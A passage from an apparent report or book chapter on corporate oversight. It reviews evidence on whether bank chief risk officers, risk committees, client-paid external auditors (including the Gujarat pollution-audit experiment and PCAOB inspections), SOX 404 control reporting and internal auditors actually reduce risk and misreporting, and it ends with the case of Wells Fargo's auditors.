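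The other proposed cause is *moral licensing*, in which people behave less carefully because they feel that they, or their organisation, have already done the right thing. Once the bank had a CRO, the managers of its trading desks may have policed themselves less because they felt that someone else was guarding against risk. For example, if the desks catch 60% of bad trades and a new CRO catches half of the rest, the share that gets through falls from 40% to 20%. If the desks then relax and catch only 20%, the share returns to 40%, and if they catch even fewer, the bank is less safe than it was without a CRO.

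Both explanations predict a rise in total derivatives holdings, so the totals can't show which is right, but records from the trading desks could. If licensing caused the rise, the records should show managers starting to send the CRO more doubtful trades, including some that the CRO refused. If the CRO's own aims caused it, they should show the CRO approving or proposing the new products.

Reverse causation is a problem here too, because a bank that planned to expand in complicated derivatives had good reason to appoint a CRO first. The flat use of futures and forwards makes it less likely that these banks were expanding all their trading, but it would also fit with banks hiring CROs specifically to manage the newer products. Using more derivatives also doesn't always mean taking more risk, since a bank can use a swap to protect itself against a change in interest rates. Pernell noted that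 many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis and had far less trouble. She asked whether Canadian CROs had a different aim or whether chief executives and investors restrained them.

### When the law required the post

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of July 2010, helped researchers avoid some of these problems. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of board members, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. The larger banks had until January 2015 to comply and the others until July 2015. The committee had to be separate from other board committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. The CRO had to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion in 2018.

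Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used a method called *difference-in-differences* to compare large banks that lacked these arrangements when the law passed with large banks that already had them. Suppose the daily volatility of shares in the banks that had to change falls from 3.0% to 2.0% after they comply, a drop of 1.0 percentage points. Over the same period, volatility at the other banks falls from 2.8% to 1.9%, a drop of 0.9 points without a new committee or CRO. The estimated effect of the new arrangements is the difference between the two drops, a reduction of 0.1 points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new arrangements.

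This subtraction matters because risk fell across the industry after the law passed. A bank that compared its own risk in 2009 and 2015 might have credited its new CRO with a drop that its competitors also had. The researchers also left out the years between the law and each bank's compliance. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, they counted the years up to 2010 as before and those from 2013 as after.

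The other method uses the size thresholds. A bank with $11 billion in assets is probably much like one with $9 billion, except that only the larger one had to have a risk committee. A sudden difference in risk at $10 billion would suggest that the committee had an effect. This comparison, called a *regression discontinuity* design, covered banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets.

The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), used data up to 2018 instead of 2015 and found no evidence that a required risk committee or CRO changed risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, the researchers' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports 120 versions of the analysis, with five measures of risk, including volatility, bad loans and the use of derivatives. Risk was significantly lower in 3%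 of the versions, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%.

If the tests used the common 5% significance threshold and the law had no effect, chance alone should make about 2.5% of the results significant in each direction, which is close to the 3%. The 14% is higher, but the 120 versions reuse the same banks, so one unusual group of banks could produce many of the significant results. The results are weak evidence that the new arrangements increased risk, and they do not suggest that the arrangements reduced it.

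The evidence on CROs is thinner than the evidence on committees. The researchers wanted to compare banks with $20 billion to $80 billion in assets on either side of the $50 billion threshold, but there were too few to run the test. The conclusion about CROs therefore depends on the difference-in-differences comparison alone. The 2019 version reported a threshold result for CROs that also showed no effect, but the later account supersedes it.

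The study is still the best evidence on what happens when an outsider orders a bank to create these positions, though it is limited mainly by the period and the banks it covers. There was no banking crisis like that of 2008 in the years after 2010, so CROs had little chance to show whether they could prevent a disaster. Banks that had found a CRO useful already had one, so the law changed only those that expected the least benefit or wanted the least interference. The result may therefore understate what a CRO does at a bank that wants one.

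### What risk committee chairs reported

*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) argues that a risk committee can be useful without reducing risk, and that its main job is to make sure the board can trust the bank's risk figures. In the paper's example, a bank's estimated *value at risk*, the loss it should exceed on only a few days, is $100 million. Without a committee, the board might believe that the true figure lies anywhere between $75 million and $125 million. With one, it might narrow that range to $90 million to $110 million. A board that wants the true figure to stay below $125 million could then raise its limit on the estimate from $100 million to about $114 million, and the bank would take more risk.

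Their data are consistent with this theory. In 2006, 34 of the 95 banks with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. Those 34 were no safer than the others from 2007 to 2009, and their shares may have been slightly more volatile. Risk also didn't fall when banks added a committee between 2003 and 2018, whether voluntarily or after the law passed.

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed 19 risk committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks, in conversations that averaged more than two hours. All 18 chairs who named their main contact inside the company named the CRO. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs gave an average of 1.7 for how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy. On a similar scale, they rated the difficulty of staying sceptical at 1.8. At the banks, regulatory matters took up half of the committee's meeting time.

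Committees may rarely disagree with management because weak proposals are changed or dropped before the meeting. Several chairs said that managers discussed proposals with them beforehand. In the trading-floor model, much of an independent risk manager's effect likewise comes from deterring bad proposals. But a committee that trusted management too much would also rarely disagree. The interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the chairs were judging their own work and only 19 people from a list of 203 companies took part.

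The chairs' comments about their sources are more informative. If a committee learns about the bank mainly from the CRO, it will miss whatever the CRO leaves out, and a CRO who depends on the chief executive has a reason to leave things out. Some committees have protection against this. Under Bank of America's charter, the committee approves the CRO's appointment and removal, and at Huntington Bancshares, a regional bank, the committee also approves the CRO's pay. One chair described questioning people a level below the senior managers to see whether their answers were consistent. Another recalled that a former chief executive had long resisted having a risk committee.

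### Whether standing explains the difference

One possible explanation for these differing results is that the CRO's standing, information and reporting line matter, while the post alone does little. This would explain why Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no effect when they measured whether a bank had a committee or a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli, and Aebi and colleagues, found effects when they measured how much influence the CRO was likely to have. It also fits the distinction between formal and real authority, since creating the post is easier than giving its holder influence over traders.

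The definitions support this reading to some extent. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted an executive as a CRO only if the job title contained the word "risk". Ellul and Yerramilli also counted people such as a chief credit officer with bank-wide duties. Their 2010 score measured the CRO's rank and pay and the quality of the board's risk committee, but not whether the bank had a CRO. Making the CRO one of a bank's five highest earners costs the bank more than giving someone a new title, and is harder to do merely for show.

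The studies also differ in how well they deal with reverse causation. Those that found a benefit looked at banks that had chosen their own arrangements. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked at changes required by law and found no benefit, and Stulz and colleagues found no fall in risk even at banks that had added a committee voluntarily. The benefit of higher standing might disappear if banks were forced to pay their CROs more or change their reporting lines, just as the apparent benefit of having a CRO did not show up when the law required one. None of the researchers observed such a change in standing. The closest test is the Dodd-Frank requirement, which included a reporting line to the risk committee and did not measurably reduce risk. That test is incomplete because the researchers could not tell from company filings whether CROs really reported to the committee.

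Pernell, Jung and Dobbin argue that CROs did have standing, because chief executives had moved them into the top ranks to satisfy regulators. If these CROs used their influence to promote profitable new derivatives, more standing would have meant more risk. Standing helps a CRO achieve whatever they are aiming for, so a bank would need to look at what it rewards the CRO for before giving the job more power.

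Appointing a CRO because a rule requires it probably does not make a bank safer in ordinary years. A CRO who has high rank, direct access to the board and the aim of limiting losses may well make it safer, particularly in a crisis. But cautious banks tend to hire such CROs, which probably explains part of the difference in safety between banks that have them and banks that don't.

### Silicon Valley Bank's empty post

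Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors from California, had no CRO for about eight months of 2022. It had more than $200 billion in assets at the end of that year, far above the size at which American law requires a CRO. The bank failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of what had gone wrong. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It had exceeded its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it changed its model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which lowered the measured risk although the bank still held the same bonds. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Senior executives'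 pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk.

The bank had a CRO when it began exceeding its limits and when it bought many of the bonds, so the vacancy did not cause either. By the time the CRO left, interest rates were already rising and the bonds were losing value. The vacancy may also have been a symptom of weak risk management, since a bank that goes eight months without a CRO may not have listened closely to the last one. The same problem of reverse causation complicates the larger studies.

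During the vacancy, a CRO could have challenged the new assumption about deposits and warned the board's risk committee about the hedges. But the Federal Reserve's supervisors did warn the bank in May 2022 that its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were all deficient. Selling the bonds would have meant admitting losses, and new hedges would have become more expensive as rates rose. A CRO with the power to block the removal of hedges could have kept some of the protection in place, but one who could only advise would have had to persuade executives whose pay depended on short-term earnings.

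## External auditors who are chosen and paid by the companies they audit

Unlike a bank's chief risk officer, an external auditor doesn't work for the company she examines, so its chief executive can't demote her or cut her salary. But he may be able to move the account to another audit firm, because in most audit markets the company chooses its auditor and pays the fee. The best evidence of how this arrangement affects real audits comes from factories in western India.

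### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. A plant typically hired a private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons. They measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and sent the results to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's strict rules. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to audit. A plant that filed no report risked closure.

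These rules seem to have achieved little. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, and auditors and plant managers said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Proper visits and laboratory tests cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to have the audit requirement scrapped because the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but it lost.

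### Four changes to the rules

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use these private auditors. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. *Random assignment*: the researchers picked each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
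2. *Central payment*: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a pool of money raised for the study.
3. *Re-measurement*: staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. *Pay for accuracy*, in the second year only: the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

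Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect a check. This let the researchers compare an auditor's reading with an independent one at the same plant, under both sets of rules.

### Reported and re-measured pollution

The clearest pattern was in readings of particles in chimney gases, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of plants as just inside the limit (75% to 100% of it) and 7% as above it. The colleges found 19% just inside and 59% above. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying only to flatter the client would have no reason to hide a very clean reading, so some auditors probably wrote down a number within the limit without measuring anything.

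Across all pollutants, 56% of re-measured readings at these plants met the legal limit, but auditors overstated this share by about 29 percentage points. The new rules cut the overstatement by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of plants just inside the particle limit, compared with 14% when the plants were re-measured.

Auditors announced their visits in advance, so some plants may have run their filters harder on the day of the audit. That could explain part of the gap between the audits and the surprise checks. It doesn't explain why so many audit readings fell just below the limit, or why the gap was so much smaller under the new rules.

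In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, mainly because of lower water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for some of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them remained above the limit.

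The regulator was most likely to penalize the plants with the highest pollution readings. In its inspections, readings of up to 1.5 times the limit led to a closure warning or a power cut in fewer than 10% of cases, while readings above ten times the limit did so in more than 70%. Accurate audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost around $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

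### Which of the four changes mattered

The experiment tested the changes as a package because there were too few plants to test each one separately. It therefore cannot show what any one change would do alone, including changing who pays the auditors.

Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the average old one. On those averages, an auditor who expected no checks would have made the most money by taking the higher fee and still inventing readings. Higher pay probably helped only by giving auditors more to lose if they were caught in a check.

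The evidence for paying auditors for accuracy is better. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been drifting down, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the auditors' bonus began. No such jump occurred at the other plants. But the bonus began at all the plants under the new rules at once, so another change at those plants that January could have caused the jump. Re-measurement may also have had its own effect, because auditors at plants under the old rules reported more accurately after the colleges had re-measured pollution at one of their clients.

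The parts also seem to depend on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have won more business even with occasional checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors but never checked them, a plant could have paid its auditor privately for a good report, as in Kofman and Lawarree's models of collusion.

How widely the Gujarat result applies depends on whether someone can repeat the auditor's measurement. A college can check a pollution reading by sampling the same chimney ten days later. But many disputed figures in company accounts are estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills, and a second honest auditor may reach a different number. Paying financial auditors to match a second auditor's figure could reward them for guessing it. Random checks would work better on parts of an audit with a definite answer, such as whether the auditor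 counted the stock in a warehouse. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

### Factory inspections for global supply chains

Large companies often send auditors to the factories that make their goods, which raises the same questions about who pays. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when an individual auditor had been to the factory before, and when the team was all male or had less training or experience. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the research on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher educational credentials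 did not.

These auditors were not randomly assigned, and some of the patterns have innocent explanations. A returning auditor may report fewer violations because the factory fixed the earlier ones. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that don't. The finding on training is harder to explain this way, since an auditor's training does nothing to improve the factory. Unless buyers sent their best-trained teams to the worst factories, the less trained teams were probably missing violations. Changing who pays for audits would not help auditors who can't recognise violations such as a blocked fire exit or a false timesheet.

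Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

### What inspectors find in American company audits

Since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation set up by Congress, has overseen American auditors of listed companies. It inspects the six largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors review the files of selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the signed opinion. Audits that lacked enough evidence appear in Part I.A of the firm's public inspection report. The *deficiency rate* is the share of inspected audits that appear there.

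The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six firms on 13 August 2026. The rates in the table come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
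| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

The four largest firms, the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8% in 2025, down from 20% in 2024. The rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

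A company's accounts can be correct even when its audit is deficient, because the auditor may have signed them without enough evidence. The deficiency rates also do not describe all of a firm's audits. According to the PCAOB's 2026 report on Deloitte, inspectors choose most files because they suspect a higher risk of serious misstatement, and only some at random. In a 2026 report on EY's firm in Panama, the PCAOB cautions that the audits it reviews are not necessarily representative and that its findings cover only the portions inspected.

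A firm's measured deficiency rate can change with the mix of audits inspectors select, even if the quality of its work stays the same. For example, a hypothetical firm might perform 100 difficult audits, of which 20% are deficient, and 900 simple ones, of which 2% are deficient, for a true overall rate of 3.8%. If inspectors select 54 difficult audits and 10 simple ones, they should expect to find about 11 deficient audits out of 64, or 17%. If they select 34 difficult and 30 simple audits the next year, the expected rate falls to about 12%.

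### Whether the improvement in 2025 was real

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in one year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that earlier trends would have led to a combined rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. He puts the odds that random variation alone explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. His calculation doesn't show whether the drop came from better auditing, gentler inspectors or a different choice of files.

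Kramer also points out that the PCAOB dated two of the four reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, whereas all four had the same date the previous year. A firm can challenge draft findings before the PCAOB's board, and can then ask the SEC, the securities regulator that supervises the PCAOB, to review the final ones. Kramer suspects that some firms had findings removed this way, probably by the board. He admits he is speculating, because the law keeps the process secret.

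There is some evidence against Kramer's suspicion that the largest firms received favours. EY forecast a deficiency rate below 10% in October 2025, four months before the PCAOB's present chair took office, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025), so the new chair did not arrange the good result at the last minute. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB's inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But the forecast does not rule out gentler inspections earlier in 2025, and the brokerage results do not show whether the largest firms received favours.

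The Big Four most likely did improve, since their rates were already falling in 2024 and the two smaller firms also improved. The published figures can't show how much of the last drop reflects better work. Companies could find out more about their own auditors. Kramer notes that audit committees, the board committees that deal with auditors, may ask a firm what its draft report contained and why anything changed.

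### The PCAOB's position in late 2026

The House of Representatives passed a provision to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate removed it. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog post. The PCAOB still inspects firms and makes rules, and it issued a new proposal on 3 November 2026, according to Corso (2026) in *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*. Its penalties in auditing cases totaled $17.6 million in 2025, half the 2024 total but above the average for the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

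The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus less on individual audits and more on each firm's quality control, meaning its governance, culture and ways of finding and fixing mistakes. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* quotes him as saying that inspectors would judge whether the whole system "consistently produces high-quality audits". Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that on 2 November the SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard this plan depends on.

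Inspecting a firm's quality control could reveal why it keeps making the same mistake, which a few dozen audit files may not. But inspectors would then look more at the firm's official procedures and less at its audits, which would make Bromley and Powell's conscientious but pointless compliance harder to spot. The risk is smaller if inspectors still open enough files to see whether the procedures work. In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Law360 reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

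### Whether someone else should choose and pay the auditor

Defenders of client-paid audits argue partly that auditors will report accurately to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that this incentive is stronger where a few large firms dominate the market. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but false reporting was still widespread. They argue from recent American history that even a market with very few firms needs a regulator. The Big Four's lower deficiency rates are consistent with the reputation argument, but larger firms can also spend more on training and technology, and their audits may differ from smaller firms'.

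Reputation also depends on what clients find out. The PCAOB sends its findings about a particular company's audit to the audit firm, and no rule requires anyone to pass them on to the company's board. National Law Review's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* advises directors to ask for them every year. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix problems, but a board choosing an auditor may not know about them.

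Liability is a weaker argument for letting the client pay. Investors who lose money can sue a careless auditor whoever paid her, so paying auditors from a central pool would not necessarily remove that threat. A pool might even lead auditors to demand more protection from lawsuits, because an assigned auditor could not turn down a client she considered too risky. In Gujarat, auditors could lose their certificates for false reports under both the old and new rules, but the threat had little force under the old rules because hardly anyone checked.

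The strongest argument for keeping the same auditor is that a large company's accounts take time to learn. An auditor in her first year may not notice that a figure has changed from earlier years, and new auditors also cost more. But established auditors may have become too comfortable with the client, and the supplier audits cannot show which effect is larger. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year.

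Making companies change auditors regularly probably does too little on its own. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring it, but Congress left it out of the 2002 law that created the PCAOB. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and auditors falsified readings anyway. Each new auditor still got the job from the plant and could hope to win other clients by being lenient.

For the same reason, the right to choose the auditor probably matters more than the source of the money. A company that must pay a fixed fee but cannot pick or dismiss its auditor gains little influence by paying, while a company that can pick its auditor can reward a lenient one even when the fee comes from a pool. But whoever assigned auditors would have a great deal of power. If that were the PCAOB, the political pressure that Kramer describes could affect the choice of auditors as well as the inspection of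 their work.

Close inspection might achieve much of the same benefit even if clients keep paying their auditors. The Big Four's deficiency rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022 and then fell by more than two-thirds, while clients paid throughout. Even if only part of that fall was real, audit quality depends on more than who pays. But inspectors see only a few dozen audits per firm each year, mostly chosen for their risk, and they can't check many of the auditors' judgments against a second measurement, as they could with a chimney reading.

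A trial could randomly assign auditors to some small listed companies for several years at a fixed fee, and let similar companies choose their own. Researchers could then compare how often each group later had to correct its accounts. Serious corrections are rare, so the trial would need many companies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market where someone other than the audited company hired the auditor, so there was no known system to study instead.

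## Company reports on internal controls and the internal auditors behind them

Large American listed companies pay their external auditors for two opinions, one on the accounts and one on the controls behind them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also created the PCAOB, requires the second. Congress wanted investors to hear about weak controls before a false figure appeared in the accounts.

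### What section 404 requires

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result in the annual report. At larger companies, the external auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them. The most serious finding is a *material weakness*, a flaw that could let a significant misstatement go uncaught. A company that has one can't report that its controls are effective.

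A company can have a weakness in its internal controls even when its accounts contain no errors. Suppose a manufacturer's sales manager can record a sale before the goods leave the warehouse, and nobody compares his entries with the shipping records. If he is careful and honest, every figure in this year's accounts may be right. The company must still report the weakness, because nothing would stop him or his successor from inventing sales.

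Outsiders normally can't tell a company with sound controls from one that hasn't reported its weak ones. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) therefore studied companies that later restated (corrected) their published accounts and whose errors they could link to control weaknesses, so every company in the sample had something to report. According to a summary of the research (Rice and Weber, 2011), 32.4% of the companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective. The share reporting weaknesses also fell over time, so a drop in reported weaknesses need not mean that controls were getting better.

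Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside financing, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of such problems, or had recently changed managers or auditors. A new finance director may notice more problems than the previous one did, and can also blame them on that person.

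The 32.4% figure may be too low for all companies with weak controls. Suppose 100 companies have a weakness and 80 report it. Reporting leads to repairs and closer checking, so only 8 of those 80 later restate their accounts, compared with 10 of the 20 that did not report. A researcher who looked only at the 18 companies that restated would find that 44% had reported their weakness, although 80% of the full group had. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies that never restate. They are especially cautious about their finding that clients of the largest audit firms reported less often, because auditors also affect whether a company has to restate.

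### What companies gained by staying silent

Rice and Weber then worked with Biyu Wu on a 2015 article, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, which examined what happened to companies after they restated. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises the results. The sample was 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. Only 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak.

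The researchers found no evidence that silence made a penalty more likely. Companies that had given a warning generally fared worse:

| Event | How much more likely for companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the SEC | about 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| Change of top management | 15% to 26% |
| Change of external auditor | 6% to 9% |

These comparisons allow for the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the stock market reacted. The pattern also held among companies that showed signs of deliberate misstatement. Rice, Weber and Wu argue that this pattern arises because a company that has published a weakness can't plausibly claim later that its managers didn't know about it.

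Companies that reported a weakness and fixed it in time never had to restate, so they don't appear in this sample. The departures also weren't necessarily all punishments, since a board that takes controls seriously may replace a finance director as part of fixing them.

Even so, the incentive is a bad one. Suppose a finance director finds a weakness that carries a 10% chance of a restatement, and repairing it would cut that chance to 4%. After a restatement, her chance of losing her job would be 30% if the company had not reported the weakness and 50% if it had. Her overall chance of losing her job is therefore 3% if she does nothing, 2% if she repairs the weakness and reports it, and 1.2% if she repairs it without reporting it. This gives her a reason to fix the problem but not to tell investors. If she can't fix it in time, reporting it raises her risk from 3% to 5%, which gives her some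 reason not to look for weaknesses that would be expensive to repair.

Rice, Weber and Wu want regulators to enforce the requirement strictly, and note that federal law already prohibits companies from making misleading statements about important facts. They concede that strict enforcement would be difficult because assessing controls involves so much judgment. A company that honestly missed a weakness can look much like one that hid it.

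### Evidence that control audits are useful

When companies do report weaknesses, the reports are a useful warning of fraud. Ege and colleagues compared auditors' opinions on controls from 2004 to 2007 with later revelations of fraud by top managers. Companies with a reported material weakness were more likely to have such a fraud come to light. Weak controls may have given those managers an opportunity, or managers who neglect controls may also be more willing to cheat. Ege told the American Accounting Association (2017) that the link might explain why some companies are reluctant to report weaknesses. His study didn't consider what control audits cost, but he thought legislators should "think extra hard" before cutting back the requirement for them.

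Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found in 2008 that companies whose auditors confirmed the repair of a control weakness went on to produce more reliable accounts than companies that left their weaknesses unrepaired. This comes closer to showing that control audits improve reporting, but a company that repairs its controls has often changed other things too, such as its finance staff.

These findings are compatible with Rice and Weber's. Investors have good reason to worry when an auditor reports a material weakness, but a clean opinion is only slightly reassuring. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have weak controls, and auditors report weaknesses at 32 of those 100 and at none of the other 900. Of the 968 companies with clean opinions, 68 still have weak controls, so a clean opinion lowers the chance of weak controls only from 10% to 7%.

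### Pressure on internal auditors

Section 404 covers only controls over financial reporting. If a company mistreats its customers without distorting its accounts, the board depends more on its internal auditors, the third of the three lines. They should answer to the board, but executives can still pressure them. Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at the audit firm Deloitte, studied this pressure for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors.

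In a survey of 494 chief audit executives in North America, nearly 55% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. In addition, 49% said that someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area. This may matter more, because an auditor who drops a finding usually leaves a draft behind, while a skipped audit produces no finding at all. According to the Journal of Accountancy, 32% had been asked to audit low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody.

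The research also drew on 23 interviews and a focus group. Miller's slides on it mention a chief audit executive whose future job opportunities were threatened for continuing an audit. Rittenberg described pressure to keep a finding from certain people so that they could plausibly deny knowing about it. The 2015 penalties study suggests why an executive might want to be able to deny knowledge of a finding.

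These percentages could be this high even if few audit departments were under pressure at any one time. An auditor with a 4% chance of receiving such an instruction each year would have a 56% chance of receiving at least one in 20 years. Richard Chambers, then the institute's president, said he wouldn't call the pressure commonplace, but that it was "not that uncommon, either". Auditors who had been pressured may also have been more likely to answer, and the percentages don't show how many of those pressured obeyed.

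The Institute of Internal Auditors asked a similar question in a 2015 survey of 14,518 respondents from 166 countries. According to the magazine CFO, 23% said they had been directed to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid, and 11% preferred not to answer. Accounting Today's *Internal auditors confront ethical pressures* reports that 29% of chief audit executives and 20% of junior staff had been given such directions. But 14% of the staff declined to answer, compared with 5% of the chiefs. If everyone who declined had been given such directions, the figure would be 34% for both groups, so senior auditors may not face more of this pressure.

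In a more recent poll at an Australian conference of the institute, one in seven internal auditors reported having been sanctioned for an unfavourable report (King, 2022, *Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'*). The sanctions ranged from bullying by colleagues to dismissal. Conference attendees may not be typical of the profession, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### What Wells Fargo's auditors knew

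The retail division of Wells Fargo, one of America's largest banks, had more than 6,000 branches and set demanding sales goals for its employees. Those who fell short could lose their jobs. Thousands of employees opened accounts or moved money without customers' permission, or falsely told customers that certain products came only as a package. The bank fired 5,300 people for sales misconduct over five years, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. Regulators have estimated that employees opened millions of unauthorised accounts, although lawyers for the bank's former executives dispute the method behind that estimate.

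The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought a case against David Julian, the bank's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who ran the audits of its retail division. The OCC issued its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) after a 38-day hearing. Both men later settled without admitting the allegations, so the OCC's conclusions about them remain disputed. But the decision draws on the bank's own emails and reports and on the men's testimony.

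In January 2013 a member of McLinko's staff told him that the bank's head of investigations considered sales misconduct his "#1 concern" and blamed much of it on sales goals. That August, McLinko received a report of 822 cases in one quarter. In October the *Los Angeles Times* published the first of two articles about the problem, and Julian raised it with the bank's senior risk committee. The committee's quarterly reports then rated sales practices a high risk almost continuously until the scandal broke in September 2016.

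Julian and McLinko did not respond by auditing the branches. The audits Julian cited to the board's audit committee in 2014 covered telephone and online sales. In June 2015 the OCC criticised the bank's limited auditing of sales practices. The bank promised a comprehensive approach and named McLinko as one of those responsible for it. An audit of how branches opened accounts was due that year, the only audit planned for 2014 to 2016 that would have covered the misconduct in branches. In October McLinko approved removing sales practices from it.

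### Why the audit reports changed little

The board's audit committee did not hear about the change in the audit's focus. In November 2015 and February 2016, it received reports that the audit would focus on "account-opening and sales practices". Julian testified that he didn't learn of the change until March 2016. Later reports mentioned only account opening.

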